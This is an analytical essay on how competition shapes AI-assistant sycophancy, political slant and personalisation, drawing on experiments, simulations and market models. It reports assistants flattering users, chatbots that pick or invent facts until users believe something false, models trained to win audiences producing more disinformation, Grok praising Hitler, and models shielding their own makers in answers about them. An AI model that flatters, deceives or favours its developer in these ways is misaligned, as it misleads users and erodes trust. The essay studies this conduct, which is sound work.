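If they are naive and take the messages at face value, the tenant expects a fall of 5.5 per cent and the neighbour a rise of 7.5 per cent. The gap is now 13 points, which is wider than it would be with discounting but still much narrower than before. In general, the gap changes by

*w*[2(β − β̄) − Δμ]

where Δμ is the original gap. For naive users, who assume that β̄ is zero, advice widens the gap only if 2β is greater than Δμ. In other words, the AI's two answers would have to be further apart than the two users were to begin with. An assistant that moves its answers only part of the way toward what each user believes can't drive them apart in this model, even if neither of them suspects anything.

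The experiment's main result is weak evidence that people discount flattery, because naive users would also have converged. Better evidence is that people who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than people who used them less, as we would expect if experience had taught them how much to discount flattery. But regular users may simply trust AI more, and in the model a larger *w* also increases convergence.

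Under the model, if people correctly anticipated the ordinary assistant's sycophancy, they gave its advice a weight of about 0.21, since it narrowed a gap of 1.03 by 0.22. To cancel nearly all of that convergence, the more sycophantic version must have shifted each user by about 0.44 standard deviations more than she allowed for. Even this large unexpected shift didn't push people further apart than they would have been without a chat.

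Discounting has a cost when flattery is unpredictable. Users can subtract an average, but they can't know how far a particular answer departs from it. The model treats this uncertainty like any other noise in the AI's advice:

*w* = σ²(prior) / [σ²(prior) + σ²(AI) + σ²(β)]

The three σ² terms measure uncertainty about the user's own belief, the AI's estimate and the AI's level of sycophancy. If the first two are equal and the AI's sycophancy is perfectly predictable, *w* is a half. If its sycophancy is as uncertain as the other two, *w* falls to a third, and even a perfectly rational user learns less from the AI. A company that often changes its assistant's manner, as OpenAI did before and after the GPT-4o protest, may therefore make the assistant's advice less useful even if the average level of flattery stays the same.

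### When the user keeps talking

Chandra and colleagues' simulation is a harder test of discounting, because the chatbot responds to the user's latest opinion over 100 rounds. The simulated user starts undecided about a claim, such as that vaccines are dangerous, and says what she thinks in each round. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing toward the truth, and mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever best supports the opinion she has just given and, in some versions, can also make things up.

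If the user takes every fact at face value, each one that supports the false claim multiplies its odds by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). After hearing twelve more facts for the claim than against it, she is over 99 per cent sure of it, which the researchers call a catastrophic spiral. An impartial chatbot gives her a fact that supports the false claim 40 per cent of the time. A fully sycophantic chatbot that sticks to true facts chooses between two, and when she leans toward the claim, it can give her a supporting fact if at least one of them supports it. It therefore gives her a supporting fact in 64 per cent of the rounds where she leans toward the claim, compared with 16 per cent of those where she leans toward the truth, so her belief can keep growing once she leans toward the claim.

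The researchers then simulated an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but doesn't know how often. At first she thinks every rate from zero to 100 per cent is equally likely, and she estimates the rate from its answers while also learning about the claim. On average, informed users learned roughly how sycophantic their chatbot was, and discounting its answers made them spiral much less often than naive users.

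Informed users still spiralled more often than users of an impartial chatbot when the chatbot could invent facts and was sycophantic between 10 and 50 per cent of the time. At higher rates, they noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. Sycophancy was harder to detect in a chatbot that only selected among true facts, and the risk was above the impartial level at every rate from 20 per cent upward.

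Someone who starts with even odds, updates her beliefs correctly and understands how the chatbot behaves can be 99 per cent sure of something false in at most one conversation in 99. That limit is an average over all the rates she considered possible, and the error may be more common at particular rates. Real people don't reason perfectly, so their risk could be considerably higher.

In both the simulation and Conlon and Schwardmann's model, therefore, discounting works for the average user. The two differ partly because the simulation also includes rare disasters, which an experiment with 1,510 people and three-minute chats would almost certainly miss. If one user in a thousand eventually spiralled, that would be a million people among a billion users, but we would expect only one or two in the sample, and three minutes would hardly be long enough for it to happen.

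The two also make different assumptions about how flattery works. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, the AI's message always contains its honest estimate, and a user who knows how far the message is shifted can recover that estimate. If a chatbot invents facts or leaves them out, the user may have no honest estimate to recover. If it tells everyone they are right, she can learn to ignore it but can't learn from it whether she is right.

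Moderate flattery may also be the most sustainable strategy for a company, since the simulated users lost trust in a chatbot that flattered them constantly. Users could then punish blatant flattery, as they appeared to do in April 2025, without making assistants honest.

### Are assistants becoming more sycophantic?

To see what companies supply, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including some models released in 2026, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each of the thirty tasks had two messages that leaned in opposite directions. Another language model counted the arguments on each side.

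All 102 models gave more arguments for the side the user leaned toward than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version with extra instructions, so companies could evidently make their models more sycophantic than they do.

Since 2024, the share of supporting arguments has fallen by an estimated 0.24 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from no change. A rough calculation from the reported figures suggests that the data are also compatible with a rise of up to about 1.4 points a year. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, so sycophancy may have risen early and then settled, but a few models are weak evidence for this.

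Several features of the method could hide a trend. The researchers rated only each model's first answer, so they would have missed a model that gave in only after the user objected. More than a quarter of the answers contained no recognisable argument for either side. The researchers scored these as evenly balanced, which makes models look more alike. They also had to use a different rating model for models added after April 2026, because the original was no longer available. If the new one was stricter or more lenient, it could have hidden a recent change.

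The messages were also about economic decisions, so a company could have made its assistant more sycophantic about relationships without affecting these results. Because every model received the same system prompt, the comparison leaves out instructions that companies add to their own apps. Even so, this is the broadest evidence available on changes over time. Companies released dozens of competing models in these years without any clear increase in sycophancy on ordinary decisions.

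### Training a model to win an audience

The remaining worry is that competition could change models in ways nobody intends. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task came with a factual source to work from and instructions to be truthful.

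For every product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different life stories, and each picked the message they preferred. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the majority's choice. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each message. El and Zou trained the models on 1,024 items for each task, tested them on 1,024 new ones, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content.

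The table gives the main results for text feedback. A model that had gained nothing from training would win 50 per cent of contests against its untrained version.

| Task | Model | Contests won | Harmful content | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
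| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, the trained model raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts became more common in both models.

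The increases look larger in the paper's summary than in its table. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 189 per cent, from 1.7 to 4.8 posts in a hundred. The summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's increase in disinformation. Comparing results within the same model and method is fairer, and still shows an increase in deception or disinformation in most cases.

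There were two exceptions. Llama won more contests on social media while spreading less disinformation, so winning an audience doesn't always require deception. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more contests, so something about the training other than success with the audience may have caused the change.

Simulated audiences could also have different tastes from real people, so El and Zou checked one result with human participants. People comparing sales pitches from the trained and untrained versions of Llama preferred the trained version's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent. This supports the gain in sales, but the check did not cover the results for elections or social media. Larger models with more safety training might also behave differently.

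None of these tasks measures sycophancy directly, since the models wrote one message for a varied audience, without information about each reader's beliefs. The tasks most closely resemble how companies train assistants on human ratings, where raters also often reward claims they can't check.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about competition than its framing suggests. In training, each model competed only with its own alternative messages, so a monopolist could have trained its model the same way. Rivalry would make the problem worse if it led companies to give more weight to what users like and less to what is true. Researchers could test this by training several models against one another, varying how many users each could lose, and checking whether deception increases with the number of rivals.

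## Political assistants and companion apps as niche products

Users disagree about politics much more than about warmth, so if competition makes assistants differ, they should differ in politics first. One large company, xAI, has moved away from its rivals politically, but its owner's wishes explain this at least as well as its users' wishes do. The other large assistants remain politically similar. Companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance, are the most likely to show niche capture because a personality is most of what they sell.

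### Grok and its owner

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company. According to Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), its leadership presented Grok as an alternative to assistants it considered too "woke". An audit in 2023 nevertheless found that Grok leaned left, and the company promised to make it more neutral.

In 2025 the New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok, repeating them with the different system prompts xAI had used over time. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports how Grok's answers changed on whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In May, Grok declined to say. In June, after it said that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July xAI had instructed Grok in its prompt to be politically incorrect, and it answered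 that the left had been associated with more violence. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and that after Musk objected, the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns.

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, according to Czopek (2025). Within days Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction, then brought back a similar one on 15 July. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) reports that, on ordinary questions, more than half of Grok's answers had moved right by 11 July, but about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues.

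xAI also sold businesses a version without these instructions, and its answers to the same questions were close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. One company was therefore offering two political positions based on the same model: a right-leaning one for the audience on X, Musk's social network, and a more neutral one for firms, whose staff and customers have mixed politics. A company that simply followed demand might do the same. But we can't tell whether demand was the reason, because Musk and his fans on X wanted the same change.

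More recent changes are probably in the model itself, since Timoneda found them without using the version of Grok on X. In this experiment, scripted users revealed their views on abortion in small talk, asked whether it should be legal and then pressed twice for a direct answer. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). When Grok 3 took a position, it told both sides roughly what they wanted to hear, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3, tested five months later, still pandered to conservatives but no longer to liberals, averaging 0.8 for strong conservatives and between 3.9 and 4.7 for strong liberals. Both versions declined to take a position in most of their answers, so these averages are based on a minority of them. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended the change.

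### Smaller partisan chatbots

Other companies have aimed at conservatives more openly. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* names Gab AI and Truth Search, both from conservative social media companies. Truth Search runs on technology from the search company Perplexity but draws on different sources. In one answer, it recommended relying on outlets from across the political spectrum, but four of the five sources it cited were Fox News articles, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Truth Social rolled out an AI Chatbot* (2025).

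Gab's chief executive, Andrew Torba, told users that its model, Arya, was the only one that consistently tested as right-wing, according to Blue Square Alliance, a group that campaigns against antisemitism. But in a Washington Post test in June 2026, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The article suggests that Grok still leans left on many questions because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or on their output. The same may be true of Arya. Changing a model's slant with a system prompt is cheap but apparently unreliable, so the market may offer fewer distinct political positions than its advertising implies.

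Gab has a small audience of its own, but its chatbot also answers people on X, where Grok has a much greater reach. The same group, under its earlier name, FCAS, counted 5.8 million accounts that had tagged Grok in over 44 million posts after X introduced the feature in March 2025. Grok's replies to these posts are public, unlike private chats, which is why so many people noticed the July incident at once.

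### Where the main assistants sit

Researchers have measured political slant in several ways. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans assess answers from 24 models to questions on 30 political topics. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates fill in, then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real referendums. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, had eight models act out political conflicts, such as a dispute over forming a union at work. The Washington Post checked whether short answers argued for one side or both, as described in Schaul (2026), *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*

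| Test | Other models | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Americans' ratings, 2025 | OpenAI's furthest left, Google's close to neutral | Second furthest left |
| Swiss questionnaire, 2025–26 | Centre-left | Centre-left |
| Swiss referendums | Mostly closest to centrist parties | Voted no on 45 of 48 |
| Acted conflicts, 2026 (−100 is right, +100 is left) | +25 to +39 | −8, not clearly different from zero |
| Washington Post, June 2026 | Left-leaning or two-sided | More right-leaning answers than any other model, but even more left-leaning ones |

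Grok has moved away from the other models on some of these tests. There is no sign that its rivals responded by moving left, although the 2005 model of newspapers competing on price predicts that they would. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of older and newer models and found that the newer model was further left in six pairs and further right in the other six. The leading models also agreed with one another more than politicians from the same Swiss party did.

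Similar training data and methods are a more likely cause of this closeness than competition for users, which doesn't explain why free assistants would converge to the left of centre. The assistants differ more in how readily they take a side than in which side they take. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers to the Post's questions, while Gemini gave both sides in over 90 per cent, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*. In Timoneda's abortion conversations, GPT-5.5 took a position 93 per cent of the time and Google's Gemma never did.

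The results also depend heavily on the test. A model's place on the Swiss questionnaire did not predict how it voted in the referendums. Grok rejected progressive and conservative proposals at almost the same rate, which looks more like caution about change than a political slant. On Anthropic's test of whether models treat opposing requests alike, Grok 4 scored 96 per cent, slightly above two Claude models at 95 and well above GPT-5 at 89, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*. Yet in a study of news questions by the company Forum AI, Grok's biased answers mostly leaned right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Grok made a factual error in nearly 52 per cent of its answers about elections, compared with 36 per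 cent for the four chatbots together. Users who chose Grok for its politics may therefore have given up some accuracy.

### Do users want a slanted assistant?

The Stanford ratings give only limited support to the idea that people enjoy having their politics confirmed, and that Democrats should therefore like a left-leaning assistant. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans saw a left slant in models from all eight companies tested, and Democrats saw it in models from seven. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people rated the answers as less biased and of higher quality, and said they trusted them more. They were also more willing to consider using the model, though the paper describes this increase as modest and attributes it to Republicans.

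These people were judging answers and might choose differently over months of their own conversations. The questions also concerned conflicts of values, such as the death penalty, where a balanced answer is easy to defend. Hall warns that on a question of fact, an answer users perceive as neutral may not be accurate.

Other evidence suggests that people do care about an assistant's political leaning. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), 88.8 per cent of liberals chose a left-leaning chatbot and 64.2 per cent of conservatives chose a right-leaning one. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because people can prefer their own side's chatbot to the other side's and still like a neutral one best.

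An assistant that seems to favour the other side is less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT, which tried to correct an economic misconception they held, such as an inflated view of the benefits of rent control. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, next to a photograph of Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.20 for people who saw no message, so the warning made ChatGPT 28 per cent less persuasive. They also argued back more and were less willing to use AI in this way again.

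No group read that ChatGPT favoured its own party, so the experiment doesn't show whether a friendly slant would have made it more persuasive. But it does give companies that make general assistants a reason to fear a partisan reputation, even an undeserved one. Politicians regularly warn that AI is politically biased. In December 2026, Vice President JD Vance said that the people building AI would push their politics into its answers, according to *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* (Molloy, 2026).

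The US government has also asked for neutrality as a customer. In July 2025, about two weeks after Grok praised Hitler, President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sought to have federal agencies buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Because the government is a large customer, this requirement gives every seller a reason to avoid an obvious slant. But Brookings notes that the order counts concepts like systemic racism and unconscious bias as ideological, so a company could satisfy it by moving its model to the right. A company could also sell agencies a separate version, as xAI did for businesses, and leave its public assistant unchanged.

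### Slant that owners want

In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes two kinds of market in which political differences between assistants could develop, one where models compete to offer informed political views and one where a few billionaires control what people hear. To tell the two apart, researchers need cases where owners and users want different things.

News about AI companies provides such a case, since few users want an assistant to protect its maker. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Its score measures how much more favourably a company's models treated stories about their maker than we would expect from how they treated other companies and how other models treated the same stories. A score of 0 means no special treatment, while 1 would mean that a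 model was entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else.

| Company | Favouritism toward itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | None detected |

In one of the stories, journalists found in July 2025 that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering political questions, including one about Israel and the Palestinians, as SpaceDaily reported. When Finke and Casper asked Grok 4.3 how this should change a user's behaviour toward xAI, it said no changes were needed and praised the company's transparency.

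A model might develop this favouritism without anyone at the company wanting it, for example from training on employees' writing. In all four companies with a measurable effect, the newest model was the least partial, though it may also have been better at recognising a test. Competition can help with this bias. There is no evident reason for Claude or Grok to favour the other's developer, so a user who asks both gets a more balanced picture of Anthropic and xAI.

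Owners may not always use the influence they have. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared biographies of 1,614 politicians on Wikipedia and on Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia that xAI's model writes. Nine in ten Republican biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia, but the most liberal politicians' biographies read as more liberal. This could be because the model describes each politician much as supporters would. Koch and Posztos detected no extra help for Republicans whose campaigns Musk's political group had funded, although their test could have missed a small effect.

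Hidden persuasion may also achieve little. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot argued against its users' views on universal basic income whenever a conversation allowed it, but their attitudes shifted by only 0.034 standard deviations. The paper notes that users may leave a company if they detect such manipulation, so a commercial owner has little reason to try it.

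A government faces less of that pressure. On 29 September 2026 the US government launched a chatbot on America.gov that at first contradicted Trump's false claim that he won the 2020 election. It soon stopped answering some political questions, including ones about past elections, but still corrected other claims by Trump, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It isn't clear who made the change or why.

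### Companion apps

Companion apps sell an ongoing relationship with a character. Replika, which the company Luka released in 2017, gives each user one companion to name and shape, and charges for extras such as a romantic relationship. On Character.AI, people mostly talk to characters that other users have written. In 2025 Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, far fewer than ChatGPT, and revenue in the tens of millions of dollars a year. That is at most a few dollars per user a year, so most users evidently paid nothing.

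Leaving a companion app is hard for people who do become attached, because they may feel that they are ending a relationship, whereas someone who switches between general assistants loses some saved history and a familiar manner. In February 2023 Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, and many users described their companions as changed or lost. The following month, Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February. Events followed much the same course in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew and then restored GPT-4o. The evidence in both cases comes mainly from the users who protested.

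Companies can also make leaving harder. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that popular companion apps responded to more than a third of users' farewells with guilt, teasers or other pressure to keep talking. In experiments, these tactics prolonged conversations but also made people more inclined to abandon the app.

Companion apps fit niche capture better than political chatbots do. Each character closely matches a particular taste, and users can seldom check its affection against outside facts. But capture also requires that users rarely leave or hear other views, and we don't know how common that is. Many people try these apps only briefly, and those who stay may also have friends, family and a general assistant. The harm is probably concentrated among a small number of isolated or young users, whom new laws on companion chatbots are meant to protect.

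### Why large assistants may stay near the centre

A made-up example shows why a large company has little to gain from taking a side. Suppose that of 100 million people, 40 million lean left, 40 million lean right and 20 million lean neither way. A large assistant has 80 million of them as users, in the same proportions. If it slants right, it can win at most the 8 million right-leaning people who don't already use it, and it risks losing its 32 million left-leaning users. A newcomer with one million users in the same proportions could slant right and win up to 39.6 million right-leaning people, while risking only 400,000 left-leaning users.

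Timoneda adds that a partisan answer harms a large company more because more people are watching it. A newcomer has less to lose but must still persuade people to accept a weaker product for the sake of its politics, and most people also want help with work, shopping or homework. There may be more demand among people with strong views. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* found that 16 per cent of people on the far left and 15 per cent on the far right used chatbots for news, higher shares than among other people.

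A large assistant can also appeal to both sides by answering them differently. In Timoneda's abortion conversations, GPT-5.5 averaged 8.4 for strong liberals and 4.8 for strong conservatives. *AI Pandering* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Grok moved toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, although the simulated users never stated their ideology. Such an assistant can look moderate on average while telling many users what they already believe.

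## When each user gets a different model

A company that can answer each user differently can be blunt with people who like bluntness and warm with everyone else, instead of choosing one manner for all users. If its rivals can do the same, the companies no longer differ in manner and have to compete on price and quality. This can be very good for users, even when the companies have aims of their own, as long as users can tell which assistant serves them best.

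### A company at every point on the line

In the earlier model, two paid assistants sat at opposite ends of the line. Each cost $12 a month, and poor fit cost the average user another $1. Suppose both companies now learn every user's taste and match it exactly. Nobody loses anything to poor fit, and each user takes whichever assistant is cheaper, so the price falls to the companies' cost of providing it. *Competitive Effects of Mass Customization* (Loginova, 2010) reports that theorists of made-to-order products have usually reached this conclusion.

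When both assistants match each user's tastes exactly, they differ only in quality, so the better one can charge almost $6, the full value of its more reliable code, and still win every user. The assistant with less reliable code kept 42 per cent of users when the two had personalities at opposite ends of the range.

Matching an assistant's personality exactly to each user benefits users if they can see quality, but it is dangerous for an honest company if they can't. Suppose honesty costs $1 a month per user for extra fact-checking, and users notice no benefit. If the two companies' assistants are at opposite ends of the personality range, the honest company raises its price a little and still keeps 49 per cent of users. It loses them all when both companies match each user exactly, because its rival can always charge less.

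Companies may choose not to match every taste. *Customized Products* (Syam, Ruan and Hess, 2005) found that rival manufacturers customise only one of a product's two attributes, and both pick the same one, because customising both would push prices down too far. If this applies to assistants, companies might all let users adjust tone while their assistants still differ in some other way.

The best-known result about tailoring offers to each customer concerns prices, not products. In Thisse and Vives (1988), *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy*, two firms can each charge one price to everyone or a separate price to each customer. Put the assistants back at the ends of the line, with one manner each. A user at 0.25 loses 75 cents a month with the nearer assistant and $6.75 with the farther one. Even if the farther one were free, she would pay up to $6 for the nearer one, so $6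 is her price. In general, a user at *x* in the nearer assistant's half pays

12(1 − 2*x*)

which is $12 at the very end of the line and nothing in the middle. Nobody pays more than before, and each company's profit falls from $6 to $3 for every user in the market.

The companies personalise their prices anyway. If only one personalises, and its rival has to announce a single price first, the company that personalises earns $6.75 and the rival earns $1.50. Each company is therefore better off personalising whatever the other does, although both would earn more if neither did.

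Customers don't always gain from personal prices. Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, point out that when most customers have no strong preference, a single price for everyone is already low, and people who strongly prefer one product pay more when prices are personal. The users who fought to keep GPT-4o would have been among those paying more. Personal prices can also leave customers worse off overall if many people wouldn't buy at a single price, or if only some firms have the data to set them.

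Unequal data may matter more for assistants than for most products. Loginova's own model reverses the usual conclusion about made-to-order goods. She assumes that customising adds most value for people who already like the brand, partly because they know it well and have put effort into the design. If customising raises each brand's value to its customers by a quarter, two firms that both customise charge $15 instead of $12.

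Both results could hold for different parts of an assistant. Settings such as warmth should push prices down because a rival can copy them in an afternoon. But a user whose assistant has learned from two years of conversations has a reason to stay even if a rival is cheaper or more honest, because the rival can't copy that history.

### Rivals whose biases cancel

The best argument that competition protects users comes from *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, the paper with the doctor and the competing drug companies. Its main condition is that some weighted mix of the companies' interests comes close to the user's own. With two companies,

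*u* ≈ *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + *c*

where *u* is what an outcome is worth to the user, *U*₁ and *U*₂ are what it is worth to the companies, the weights are not negative, and *c* is a constant. If the two sides never differ by more than ε, then in any equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than she would with one perfectly aligned assistant.

Suppose the tenant has to decide whether to move or stay. Each choice is equally likely to be right, and choosing correctly is worth $100 to her. Two companies know which choice is right, and each also values her choosing correctly at $100. But one earns a $200 commission if she moves, and the other earns $200 if she stays. If she learns nothing useful, she will move.

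| | Tenant | Company paid if she moves | Company paid if she stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No useful advice | $50 | $250 | $50 |
| Honest advice | $100 | $200 | $200 |

The first company would rather keep her uninformed. The second gains $150 by telling her the truth, and she chooses its assistant because it serves her better. This works because the commissions add up to $200 whatever she does. Anything that makes her better off therefore raises the companies' combined payoff, so at least one of them gains by offering it.

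If both companies earned the commission when she moved, each would get $250 by leaving her uninformed and $200 by telling the truth, so neither would tell her. Flattery is more like this second case if every company earns more when users come back for praise.

The model also leaves out the motive that most plausibly leads to flattery, which is to earn money by getting people to choose an assistant and keep using it. Companies that sell subscriptions or advertising earn money mainly this way. The companies in the model earn nothing from being chosen and care about what the user does, such as which drug a doctor prescribes.

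The condition may often hold approximately. In the paper's tests on film ratings and opinion polls, a weighted mix of many AI judgments matched people's own judgments better than any single AI did.

### One public model or many private ones

The doctor is a single user. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) find that personalisation helps when many users want different things. In the personalised version of their model, each company sets behaviour separately for each user, who sees only what the company offers her. In the public version, each company releases one AI model that behaves the same way for everybody.

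Their example of how a public model can fail has two companies and two users. In a court case version, the companies are law firms on opposite sides, each running an AI legal assistant, and the users are a lawyer at each firm. Both lawyers need the same precedent, which both assistants know. A firm gains 1 point if its own lawyer finds the precedent and 2 points if the opposing lawyer gives up.

If the assistants are public and neither reveals the precedent, both lawyers give up and each firm has 2 points. If one firm's assistant revealed the precedent, it would help both lawyers, and that firm would drop to 1 point. Both assistants therefore withhold the precedent, and neither lawyer gets any help.

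If the assistants are personalised, a firm can tell only its own lawyer about the precedent and rise to 3 points. The other firm does the same, so both lawyers have the precedent and both firms end up with 1 point. Competition has helped the users and left the companies worse off, much as it did with personal prices. Collina and colleagues draw the same parallel with Thisse and Vives.

The general result assumes that each company's payoff is a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and that each user's interests are close to a weighted mix of the parts that concern her. Companies that personalise their models then serve every user about as well as a perfectly aligned assistant that knew only what all the companies know. If a user were badly served, at least one company would gain by making her a better offer, which it could do without changing what it told anyone else.

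A public model needs a stronger condition, that each company's whole payoff is close to a weighted mix of the users' interests. This rules out companies like the law firms, which want some users to do badly. One new user with unusual interests can also undo the public guarantee for everyone, whereas in the personalised version the existing users keep their protection.

Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on American survey data from 2017 and 2021, with demographic groups standing in for users and language models for companies. A weighted mix of models matched each group's answers better than the best single model or a simple average, and adding models improved the match. Among the political groups, people who called themselves very conservative were the hardest to match. Errors were about 30 to 40 per cent larger for the stronger condition.

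This evidence is encouraging but limited. The models weren't competing for users, and the test measures average errors, while the theorems depend on the worst ones. More importantly, the test counts an answer as good for a group if many of its members would give it. That is reasonable for questions of values, but on questions of fact, a model that repeated each group's mistakes would score very well.

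### Choosing by how an answer feels

Both papers by Collina and colleagues assume that users try the available models, learn how much each one helps them and pick the best. This is roughly true for a programmer. The tenant will probably never find out whether she should have moved, so she has to choose a model by how good its advice feels.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* allows for some human error. In one version, the user chooses what to do partly at random but is more likely to choose better options. Her mistakes don't consistently favour any company, whereas a naive user's mistakes all favour the assistant that flatters her.

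If users choose by felt value, the argument for competition still works, but the result is that companies compete to give each user what feels best to her. Whenever a user feels badly served, some company can win her over with an assistant she will like better. In the earlier flattery illustration, careful users would get the low level of flattery and naive users the high level that harms them.

Personalisation can reduce or worsen pandering, depending on how many users check the answers they get. In the earlier example of 100 users choosing between two free assistants, some check answers and the rest choose whichever assistant agrees with them.

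| | 30 users check | 60 users check |
|---|---|---|
| One model per company | All 100 get flattery | All 100 get honest answers |
| A model for each user | 30 get honest answers, 70 get flattery | 60 get honest answers, 40 get flattery |

When few users check their model's answers, personalisation lets those few get honest answers in a market that would otherwise flatter them. But it harms users who don't check if most others do. Suppose 60 of 100 users check and insist on honest answers. If each company offers one model, the other 40 get honest answers too, but if each user has her own model, those 40 are flattered.

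Companies would have to know which users check an assistant's answers, but they wouldn't need to set out to learn this. An assistant that adapts to each user's reactions would become more careful with those who object to mistakes and more agreeable with those who reward agreement.

Personalisation also makes it harder for users to learn from one another. If everyone uses the same model, a friend's recommendation is useful because her experience is a fair guide to what the next user will get. If the model has adapted to her, an assistant that is honest with her may flatter somebody else. For the same reason, a user who wants to discount flattery can no longer use other people's experience to judge how much to discount. A second opinion from another assistant also helps less if that assistant has adapted to the same user.

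When each user gets a different model, critics and rivals no longer have the same responses to examine. Researchers usually test assistants without any personal history, as Conlon and Schwardmann did when they sent the same messages to 102 models. Such tests can't detect flattery that depends on months of earlier conversations. Researchers can create accounts with invented histories, but they can try only a few of the possible ones. A company also can't easily publish a real user's conversations to defend itself.

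A model without memory can still adapt to its users, as GPT-5.5 did in Timoneda's conversations about abortion. Collina and colleagues use this possibility in one of their proofs, where a public model first asks the user who she is and then answers accordingly. But anyone can type another user's words into a public model and see how it replies. The tenant could also leave out her opinion about rent control and compare the answers. Neither check works properly if the assistant remembers who is asking.

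### When knowing users better leaves some of them out

Competition can also fail users who judge answers accurately. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) describes companies that want as many users as possible and users who each pick a company whose prediction is right for them. In an example with three companies, better information makes users worse off.

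Suppose 100 tenants ask whether to move. Moving is right for 60 of them and staying for the other 40, but the three assistants can't tell which tenants are which. If all three advised moving, they would share the users equally. One of them would do better by advising everyone to stay, because it would then win all 40 tenants for whom that is right. Each assistant would then give bad advice to at least 40 tenants, but every tenant could find one whose advice is right for her.

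Now the assistants learn how long each tenant has left on their lease. Moving is right for 20 of the 50 tenants with long leases and 40 of the 50 with short leases. The best single assistant makes 30 mistakes instead of 40.

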